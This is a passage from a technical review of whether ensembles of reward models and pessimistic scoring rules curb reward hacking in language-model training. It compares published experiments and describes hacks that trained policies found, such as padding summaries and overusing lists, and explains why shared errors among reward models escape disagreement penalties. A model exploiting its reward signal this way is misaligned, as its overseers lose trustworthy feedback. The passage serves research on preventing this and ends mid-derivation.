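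Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic formula depends on assuming an adversary. When they instead derive a score from a Bayesian model in which nobody works against the agent, the signs in the formula are reversed, giving $\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}]$. Uncertainty then raises the score, and at $\beta=1$ B gets 2.24, above its mean of 1.8. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify lowering a score; the reason to lower it is that optimization selects for overrated actions.

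The value of $\beta$ is also open. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training, which would leave developers with one fewer setting to choose. They acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 as well would give $\lambda=50$, which is 100 times the 0.5 they used for best-of-n and 500 times the 0.1 they used in some reinforcement learning runs. With $\lambda=50$, B would score −83.2.

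### When more approval lowers the score

A variance penalty can push the combined score below every individual score, as with the −83.2 given to an action that no approver scored below −0.8. For action B, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.53. Hahami and colleagues found the same problem with a made-up ensemble of ten models, eight of which scored a suspect response highly while two flagged it. As $\beta$ shrank, the variance-penalized score fell below the lowest of the ten scores. The entropic score can't fall below the lowest score, because it adds a non-negative term to a weighted average of the approvers' scores.

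Hahami and colleagues are right that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a combined score below all of them, but an action's true value may lie outside their range. Action C is worth less than any of the five approvers' scores, so a lower confidence bound may reasonably fall below every score when the approvers disagree. The size of the deduction is harder to defend, because it grows with the square of the spread and so quadruples when the spread doubles.

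The same formula has a second odd property. Suppose one approver raises its score $r_j$ slightly and the others stay where they are. The total changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\big(\mu-\lambda\sigma^2\big)=\frac1k\Big(1-2\lambda\,(r_j-\mu)\Big)$$

which is negative once $r_j$ exceeds the mean by more than $1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.5$ that is a single point. If four approvers give an action 1 and the fifth gives it $1+d$, the total is $1+0.2d-0.08d^2$. It peaks at 1.125 when the fifth score is 2.25, and it drops below 1 when the fifth score passes 3.5. The action then does worse than if the fifth approver had simply agreed with the others.

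Economists have long known about this flaw, because investors use the same formula to trade average return against risk. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) shows where the flaw occurs and how to repair it. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from that paper, in which two investments pay 1, 2, 3 or 4 and 1, 2, 3 or 5 in four equally likely situations. The second never pays less than the first, and it pays more in one situation. Yet with $\lambda=1$ the first scores 1.25 and the second scores 0.56, which is less than the second's lowest payment of 1.

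The variance penalty can be written as an adversary's choice of weights too, and that version reveals the cause. This adversary pays a quadratic cost where the earlier one paid a KL cost, and it may use negative weights. Its best choice is

$$q_i=\frac1k\Big(1-2\lambda\,(r_i-\mu)\Big)$$

In the second investment, the payment of 5 gets a weight of −0.875, so raising it further lowers the total. Maccheroni and colleagues fix this by forbidding negative weights, which in practice means capping the highest scores before applying the formula. The cap is $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean of the capped scores. Both investments then get a cap of 2.5 and a total of 1.625. For action B at $\lambda=2.5$, the plain variance penalty gives −2.45, the capped one gives −0.4, and the entropic score with the matching $\beta=0.2$ gives −0.48.

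The capped formula no longer lowers the result when a score rises, but anything above the cap has no effect, so the two investments get the same result. Wang, Chen and colleagues give every outcome a minimum positive weight, so a higher payment always raises the result.

This repair is less clearly needed for approval scores than for money. A payment of 5 is certainly better than a payment of 4, but an approver's score is only evidence about an action. One very high score among four moderate ones may mean that the action is unfamiliar, so lowering the total a little could be right. The standard deviation penalty has a similar effect, since raising a score lowers the total once that score is more than $\sigma/c$ above the mean. When $c=1$, scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 give a total of 0.8, while five scores of 1 give a total of 1.

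### Approvers need a common zero

All of these formulas compare scores from different reward models, and such comparisons may be meaningless when the models are trained on preferences. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a model's scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding one constant to all its scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, therefore changes none of its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the models in an ensemble have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores are meaningless.

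Subtracting 3 from both of the first approver's scores shows the damage in the example with A and B. That approver still prefers B to A by 1.5 points, but A's lowest score is now −2.0 and B's is still −0.8, so the minimum chooses B. The mean minus one standard deviation is −0.80 for A and −0.32 for B. With the variance penalty at $\lambda=0.5$, the totals are −0.32 and 0.05. All three cautious rules now choose B, the harmful action. The mean drops by 0.6 for both actions, so their order under the mean doesn't change.

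Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two sources of disagreement. In their model of an ensemble, the expected variance of the scores for a response is the variance of the approvers' offsets for that prompt plus the spread of their errors about the response. In the example, the offset adds 1.44 to A's variance, which had been 0.004, so a familiar action now looks almost as uncertain as B did before.

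One fix is to standardize each approver's scores: subtract their average over some dataset and divide by their standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab do this with data used neither for training nor in the search for high-scoring responses. They warn that it doesn't remove the offsets for individual prompts. An approver's scores can average zero over thousands of prompts and still be 3 points low on one of them.

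Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the offsets during training instead. They add a small term to the loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt $x$. It pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero and leaves their difference free. The ensemble loss in *RewardUQ* contains the same kind of term. It acts only on pairs in the training data, though, so in an unfamiliar situation the approvers could still drift apart. Reward models trained on separate labels for each response, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have a fixed zero and don't need this adjustment.

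Another option is to subtract each approver's score for a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the offset. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this because any non-linear change to a score would otherwise depend on an arbitrary constant. When they trained a model to be harmless, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was the 85th percentile of response scores for each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses.

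The choice of reference matters for a cautious rule because every approver gives the reference exactly zero, so the rule never penalizes it. With A as the reference, B's scores become 1.5, 1.3, 1.7, 1.3 and −1.8, and A ranks higher under the minimum. With B as the reference, A's lowest score is −1.7, and B ranks higher. For an agent, the reference should be an action the developer would accept as a default, such as asking the user what to do.

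Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also use their centred scores in a rule for combining reward models that judge different qualities. They convert each score into the probability that the response beats the reference, then add the logarithms of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. They compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities with one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Adding the raw scores gives both responses the same total, while the new rule makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as probable after training, relative to the other.

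The rule has much less effect on the choice between A and B. If the reference scores zero on every approver's scale, A's joint probability is about 21% and B's is about 22%, so B wins. The independence assumption is also doubtful for models that share training data.

### Approvers need a common scale

Even with offsets removed, independently trained approvers can spread their scores by different amounts. The approver with the widest spread supplies most of the lowest scores, so the minimum depends on it more than on the others. Dividing each approver's scores by their standard deviation corrects for this. Afrin and Shihab note that converting scores to ranks would not be enough, because ranks don't preserve the size of the gap between two responses.

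The overall scale of the scores also matters for the variance penalty. If all five approvers' scores are halved, the means and standard deviations are halved too, but the variances fall to a quarter. With $\lambda=0.5$, A would then get 0.50 and B 0.69, so the rule would choose B instead of A. To keep the old choice, the developer would have to double $\lambda$. The $\beta$ in the entropic score would also need adjusting, because it has the same units as the scores, but the multiplier $c$ in the standard deviation penalty would not.

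### The number of approvers changes the rule

The minimum has no setting to tune, but the size of the ensemble acts as one. Suppose the approvers' scores for an action are independent draws from the same normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* gives the formula for the expected lowest draw. The last column below shows the typical relative error, $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, of a variance estimated from the same number of draws, $k$.

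| Approvers | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Relative error of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 47% |

When the combined score is the minimum, going from three approvers to ten nearly doubles the average deduction, even though the uncertainty about the action is the same. An experiment that compares ensembles of different sizes this way therefore also compares different degrees of caution. Using the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation largely avoids this problem. Ensemble size also affects the entropic score. Hahami and colleagues show that its estimate from a finite ensemble is too high on average, so a small ensemble is less cautious than the chosen $\beta$ implies.

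The average size of the variance penalty doesn't depend on the number of approvers if the variance is computed by dividing by $k-1$, but the estimate for any one action is very noisy. With five approvers, 95% of the estimates fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance. The standard deviation is less noisy, but its typical error is about 34%, which is still large for a number used to choose between actions.

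Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the later terms of the expansion would be even noisier and the exact entropic formula is very sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. The penalty is safest when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the scores. Otherwise, the penalized score can fall below every approver's score.

Noise in the penalty also biases the agent toward actions whose penalty is too small by chance. If five approvers with independent, normally distributed errors score 100 unfamiliar, equally uncertain actions, about two of the actions will show less than a tenth of the true variance because their five scores happened to land close together. Their average scores are no more inflated than those of the other 98, but they avoid nearly all of the penalty, so the agent is more likely to choose them. With ten approvers,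 the chance of this is below one in 2,000 for each action.

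## Does training against a pessimistic score prevent reward hacking?

Researchers first tested the cautious rules against reward hacking in late 2023. In October, Coste and colleagues reported that the minimum and the variance penalty nearly eliminated overoptimization. In December, Eisenstein and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2024, reported that ensembles made reward hacking less severe but did not eliminate it. Both groups used models that are tiny by the standards of 2026, and later papers have mostly rerun the same rules as baselines for newer methods. All of these experiments concern single responses from language models, not an agent's actions.

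### A gold model as the judge

Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model takes the place of human judgement. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and human preferences. The policy, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which was labelled better. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to approximate how often human annotators disagree. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the labels.

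Each ensemble had five members, trained with very little variety. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% above the average for single reward models. With some labels flipped, the gain was about 75%, although the abstract gives it as "up to 70%". There was no overoptimization when responses were scored by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty, and scoring by the ensemble's mean led to overoptimization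 only with flipped labels.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The paper's appendix also gives win rates, which avoid this problem. With flipped labels, the ensemble's pick had a higher gold score than a single model's pick on 57.8% of prompts using the mean, 58.2% using the variance penalty and 58.3% using the minimum. With the largest reward models, the mean won 72.3% of the time and the variance penalty 73.8%. So in best-of-n, nearly all of the benefit came from using five models rather than from pessimistic scoring.

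The clean-label result is also a weak test of whether pessimistic scoring prevents overoptimization, because Coste and colleagues had difficulty producing overoptimization with this amount of search, even from single reward models. They used the flipped labels partly to induce it.

### Reinforcement learning needed a second safeguard

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Coste and colleagues ran 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the standard algorithm for training language models on a reward model's scores. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization and gave better final gold scores than the mean or a single reward model, but some overoptimization remained. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the remaining overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. Stopping overoptimization with a single reward model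 required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then performed much worse.

The claim that caution eliminates overoptimization in reinforcement learning therefore applies only to caution combined with a small KL penalty. The researchers also used the final gold score to choose the coefficient for each method in their main comparison. A developer who has only the learned reward models would need another way to choose it.

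Pessimistic scoring made more difference in policy training than in best-of-n. With the smallest reward models and flipped labels, policies trained against the mean beat those trained against single reward models on 50.8% of prompts, no better than chance. Policies trained against the minimum won on 57.9%, and those trained with the variance penalty won on 59.0%. With the largest reward models, the win rates were 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. These win rates varied by three or four points depending on which single reward model the opposing policy was trained against.

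When the policy trained against the mean with flipped labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5. With a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, it grew by only about 20%. This suggests that the penalty worked as intended, by keeping the policy to responses on which the reward models agreed.

The sample responses in the appendix show problems that the curves don't. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model wrote a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for many airlines. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself much less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when the airport is actually much closer and to the south. An end to overoptimization means only that the gold score has stopped falling, and a small policy can still write nonsense that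 gets a good gold score.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. A developer could not have avoided the ensemble by picking the single model that did best on held-out comparisons. In one best-of-n experiment, the reward model with the highest error on those comparisons did not suffer from overoptimization, while others with lower error did.

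### Human labels and five pretrainings

The reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in the last stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether more variety would help, this time with labels from people. They used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. For the third task, the reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, instead of from preferences.

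Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for every task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models that each come from a different pretrained model, while a fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues had used, combines five that come from the same one.

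The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when a model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. It gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary drawn at random. Reward models from the same pretraining scored the same picks at 2.63, and reward models from other pretrainings scored them at 2.35.

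A quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the reward model used as judge was pretrained separately from the selecting model. When the two shared a pretraining run, only about half as much of the gain disappeared, so an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning would have missed much of the overrating. Using larger reward models did not eliminate the gap.

To measure quality, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a still larger reward model on the same human data. Their win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the selected response above a response from the policy before any optimization. At the largest size, single reward models averaged 85.3% on TL;DR with 64 candidates and 77.9% on the assistant task with 32. The ensembles did better:

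| Rule | TL;DR, pretraining ensemble | TL;DR, fine-tuning ensemble | Assistant, pretraining ensemble | Assistant, fine-tuning ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

The mean came first in every column. On the assistant task, the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble even beat every other rule applied to a pretraining ensemble. The cautious rules had a small lead only on TL;DR with smaller reward models. At 220 million parameters, a pretraining ensemble scored 73.1% when the researchers subtracted the standard deviation and 72.1% when they did not.

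Varied pretraining helped, but it is expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs, and most developers have only one pretrained model to start from. Using a larger reward model can help about as much. On TL;DR, averaging five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs gave a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On the assistant task, the five smaller models did better, at 79.2% compared with 77.9%.

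The evaluator was trained on the same human data as the reward models it checked, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a large language model that had never seen the preference data, to judge which of two responses was better. In these comparisons, single reward models were again significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on TL;DR, but not on the assistant task.

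### Caution made little difference in reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO for 20,000 steps each, using several KL coefficients. Without reward hacking, a smaller coefficient should lead to better responses because it gives the policy more freedom.

Training against a pessimistic score mostly prevented reward hacking with the largest reward models. On TL;DR with a coefficient of 0.01, policies trained against a single reward model had an average evaluator score of 1.73. The average was 2.36 for policies trained against the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble, 2.37 for the mean of a pretraining ensemble, and 2.40 for that mean minus the standard deviation.

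With the smallest reward models, hacking set in. These are the evaluator's scores on the assistant task:

| Policy trained against | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
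| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score dropped when the coefficient fell from 0.05 to 0.025. The pretraining ensemble's mean held up best. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the final score by 0.20 for the fine-tuning ensemble but lowered it by 0.58 for the pretraining ensemble. The pattern was the same on TL;DR, but the changes were smaller. At the lowest coefficient, the fine-tuning ensemble gained 0.13 and the pretraining ensemble lost 0.14.

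The published figures have no margins of error, so they don't establish that pessimistic scoring does harm when the reward models are pretrained differently. But they also don't support the idea that an ensemble needs pessimistic scoring to resist hacking. In this experiment, variety among the reward models did much more to limit hacking than the rule for combining their scores.

With pretraining ensembles, the evaluator score fell only with the smallest reward models, but the policies trained against larger ones still wrote outputs that showed signs of reward hacking.

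### Hacks that ensembles did not stop

In experiments with 770-million-parameter reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways the trained policies had drifted from both the original policy and the human-labelled data.

After training against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's responses on the assistant task were lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the human-labelled data. In that data, lists were roughly as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones, so the annotators had given no sign that lists were better.

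On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied word for word from the post. In the labeled data, the preferred summaries were already slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. Training greatly amplified these tendencies, and the resulting summaries were far longer than was typical in the data.

Training for factual accuracy instead made the news summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained. These changes made factual errors easier to avoid, but they also made the summaries worse. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, perhaps because every reward model led to the same simple strategy.

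The researchers also trained a separate policy against each member of the ensemble and found the same kinds of drift. In their account, every member scored these changes as improvements because all of them extrapolated from their training data in the same wrong way. The responses resemble action C in the earlier example, which all five approvers overrated.

The ensemble in these runs used the mean, so the runs do not directly show what the minimum or a disagreement penalty would have done. If all five members overrate long summaries, the minimum overrates them too. But three of the five members raised the share of lists to about 50% when used alone, and the other two evidently did not raise it as much, so using the lowest score might have limited the lists somewhat.

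All of these runs had a KL penalty, which did not prevent the drift either. Its coefficient was 0.05 for the assistant task, 0.03 for the news summaries and 0.01 for TL;DR. These values are not comparable with Coste and colleagues' 0.01, because the reward models in the two studies score on different scales.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues also found that pessimistic ensembles alone did not stop overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The disagreement is only about whether adding a small KL penalty is enough to stop it, and the two experiments differed in several ways relevant to that question.

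The most important difference is probably the origin of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that writes them is not reward hacking by the experiment's standard. The experiment can therefore reveal only the errors that the smaller reward models make in imitating the gold model. Human labels add another source of error, because annotators do not always choose the better response.

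People's choices can lean slightly towards longer summaries throughout a dataset, and every reward model trained on it can pick up that tendency. Flipping labels at random does not reproduce this shared bias, because the flips affect long and short responses equally and so don't consistently push a reward model towards either.

Measured reward hacking also depends on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same trained policies with two evaluators. They found some reward hacking with the one trained on the shared human data and more with PaLM 2, where win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. A gold model that supplied every label is more like the first evaluator than the second.

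A third difference is how closely the policy's responses resembled the reward models' training data. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from the same policy that they later trained, so the policy's first responses were similar to that data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, a 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses in the preference data, but the policy was a different, smaller model. Their reward models therefore had to score unfamiliar kinds of responses almost from the start.

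Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues point to the length of training. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy during a run, and compared methods at equal divergence. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at that divergence, so it may not yet have discovered some hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence for each coefficient and compared the results.

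The objection that training stopped too early is reasonable, but Coste and colleagues partly answered it. They extended one set of runs to 10,000 steps, using flipped labels, 44-million-parameter reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, so stopping too early does not seem to explain the good results in their set-up. Longer training could still matter more with human labels, because the reward models then share more errors for the policy to exploit.

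### Reruns with other models

Coste and colleagues called for replications with larger language models and other datasets. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to a larger replication in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They kept the artificial judge but used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Two of their baselines were ensembles of four reward models, one using the minimum score and the other using the variance penalty.

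The good result did not hold in experiments by Dai and colleagues, who report that most of the baselines, including the ensembles, still suffered from overoptimization. Their own method gives the lowest possible value to any word choice that is very improbable under the reward model's training data. It avoided overoptimization and reached the highest gold score at all three sizes.

They attribute the ensembles' failure to unfamiliar responses that all four members overrate. As evidence, they collected responses during training and paired each with the original policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model about which response was better in 75.9% of pairs when the collected response contained only familiar word choices, but in only 58.1% when it contained unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%. Responses with unfamiliar word choices also became more common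 as training went on. This test shows that a reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar responses, but it does not show that all the members of an ensemble overrate the same ones.

It is also unclear how far the result contradicts the earlier one. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate baseline, so their ensembles may have run without it, a condition under which Coste and colleagues also found overoptimization. If they did, the rerun confirms at a larger scale that pessimistic scores alone are not enough, but it does not show whether a small KL penalty would have fixed the problem again.

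Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, come close to showing what happens in Coste and colleagues' set-up when the labels come from humans. They followed the same procedure, with PPO for 3,000 steps and a KL coefficient of 0.01, but trained their reward models on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. The ensembles had four members of 1.1 billion parameters each, so the experiment did not test larger reward models. The gold model was a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same preferences.

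When training used a single reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed, despite the KL penalty. Fu and Xue's own method merges several specialized copies of a reward model's layers into one network. Training with the two stronger versions of this method generally produced higher gold scores than training with the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, but the scores still declined after a peak.

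Fu and Xue did not compare the ensemble rules with each other, but they compared each rule with two versions of their method, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The figures give the share of prompts that the ensemble-trained policy won and lost, and the rest were ties:

| Rule used in training | Against the four-expert version | Against the six-expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | won 17.1%, lost 11.8% | won 17.6%, lost 22.0% |
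| Variance penalty | won 9.6%, lost 16.5% | won 13.7%, lost 23.9% |
| Minimum | won 9.6%, lost 27.0% | won 11.5%, lost 28.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, with the mean first and the minimum last. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the cautious rules beat the mean by seven or eight points. That advantage disappeared with human labels and a judge that had not supplied them, much as in Eisenstein and colleagues' results. However, the comparison is indirect, and most verdicts were ties.

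The reward models in this study may also have been too poor for a fair test. In a separate check on different data about which helpful answers people prefer, a single reward model of the same size picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles were right about 55% of the time, regardless of how their scores were combined.

Both reruns used the ensembles as baselines for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to tune them as carefully as the method they were promoting. A poorly chosen multiplier could explain some of the variance penalty's losses. But the minimum has no multiplier, and it did worst in Fu and Xue's comparison.

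### A task with checkable answers

All of these results depend on a model as the judge. Afrin and Shihab avoided that by using school mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five judges scored them. Afrin and Shihab then compared several rules for choosing one solution per problem, using 120 test problems.

The five judges together picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. No rule for combining their scores, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, differed reliably from the plain mean in accuracy. Every other rule except one overstated the quality of the chosen solution more than the mean did. The exception weights the judges according to how their errors vary together.

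The experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for caution. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and 41% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so one rule had few chances to do better than another.

The search was also small. Choosing among 32 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 2.5, and Eisenstein and colleagues' largest best-of-n search, with 64 candidates, reached about 3.2. Coste and colleagues searched up to a divergence of 8.4, where using the mean led to overoptimization and using the cautious rules did not. Caution may therefore help more in best-of-n when the search is very large. Search size cannot explain Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning results, because those policies moved much further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and subtracting the standard deviation still gave no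 consistent advantage over the mean.

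## Does disagreement between reward models reveal what they do not know?

In most experiments so far, penalizing disagreement between reward models has worked little better than simply averaging their scores, possibly because the models often overrated the same responses. The penalty can therefore achieve less when the models share more of their errors.

### Shared and private errors

Suppose approver $j$ gives an action the score

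$$r_j=q+c+u_j$$

where $q$ is the true value, $c$ is an error that all the approvers share, and $u_j$ is an error private to that approver. The average keeps $c$ in full, while the spread of the scores depends only on the private errors.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how far the visible spread among approvers can differ from the error of their average. If five approvers' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.8 and the private part a variance of 0.2. The typical visible spread is then $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, while the error of the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8+0.2/5}$, or about 0.92. (Afrin and Shihab divide by five instead of four when calculating the spread, which makes it 0.40.) If a developer subtracted 1.645 times a spread of 0.45, expecting the bound to hold 95% of the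 time, it would hold about 79% of the time. More approvers would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave an error with a standard deviation of 0.89.

The same calculation for other correlations, again with five approvers, gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average | Visible spread | Equivalent number of independent approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
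| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The last column is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of approvers and $\rho$ is the correlation. With five approvers, the spread understates the error when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.44.

Doubling the multiplier would correct the shortfall if it were the same for every action, but selecting the highest-scoring action makes the problem harder. In the earlier example with 100 equally good actions, a single approver overrates the winner by about 2.5. The average of five approvers with a correlation of 0.8 still overrates it by 2.3, and about 95% of that is shared error. The winner's scores are no more spread out than those of the other 99 actions, because the average and the spread of normally distributed errors are independent. A disagreement penalty can lower the score of an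 action with unusually large private errors, but it helps against shared errors only if they tend to be large on the same actions as the private errors.

The scores alone can't show whether the reward models share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to an action's true value and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. If five reward models all score an action near 2.5, its true value could be 2.5 with no shared error, or 0 with a shared error of 2.5. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measurement of quality.

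Researchers often use a stronger model as the judge for that measurement, but the judge's errors then become part of every approver's measured error, so the approvers appear to share them. Two approvers with independent errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5 if the judge's errors were as large as theirs. Afrin and Shihab show that adding a second judge solves the problem if the two judges' errors are independent of each other and of the approvers' errors. Their two judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the kind of task where developers most need learned approvers.

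### A test with known label probabilities

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the most direct early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They examined individual responses, which were summaries that people had already compared in pairs. As in Coste and colleagues' later ensembles, all the reward models started from the same pretrained network, with different random weights in the final layer. To make the models more varied, Gleave and Irving trained each one on a random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice.

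Gleave and Irving first tried active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples for people to label. If disagreement shows what the reward models have not learned, labels for the pairs with the most disagreement should improve them more than labels for random pairs. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 pairs and picked one to be labeled, until it had 4,096 labels. Picking the pair with the highest variance worked no better than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

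That result alone doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates were bad, since all the pairs might have been about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving built a second test with known answers. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated the predictions of this "oracle" as the truth. If the oracle gave the first summary a 70% chance of being preferred, they labeled it as preferred with 70% probability. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels. The gap between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's measured the ensemble's error, without any contribution from random labels.

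The rank correlation between this gap and the variance of the ensemble's predictions was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement would also have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

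The ensemble's predictions were still well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 65% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 65% of the time. But calibration is an average over many comparisons, so it can hide large errors on individual ones. Suppose an ensemble gives the favored summary a 70% chance in each of 100 comparisons, when the true chance is 90% in half of them and 50% in the rest. The favored summary wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. The labels were also noisy. The reward models agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test pairs, and Gleave and Irving think this noise often masked the epistemic uncertainty.

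Newer calibration results have the same limitation. *RewardUQ* found that ensembles and several other estimators were well calibrated on a standard set of response comparisons. Its test of the confidence bounds counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside them, so extremely wide bounds would score perfectly. The framework therefore also checks how often the bounds are narrow enough to separate the two responses, and whether they then favor the right one. No estimator was consistently best on a score that combines these checks. Model size and the starting network mattered most, and starting from a network that already worked as a reward model usually helped. Yang, Stante and colleagues deliberately left out policy training, so their results don't show how reliable the estimates remain during optimization.

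### How bad is a correlation of 0.36?

Gleave and Irving consider their uncertainty estimates poor, and point out that a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in error. But no estimator could have reached a correlation of 1, because a reward prediction with a large expected error is sometimes right by luck.

*POETS* (2026), which presents a method for optimizing language models with an ensemble of policies, includes a proof that this puts a ceiling on the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Let $V$ be the predicted variance, and suppose that it is exactly right, so that the error is $\sqrt V$ times a standard normal draw. The correlation between $V$ and the squared error then works out as

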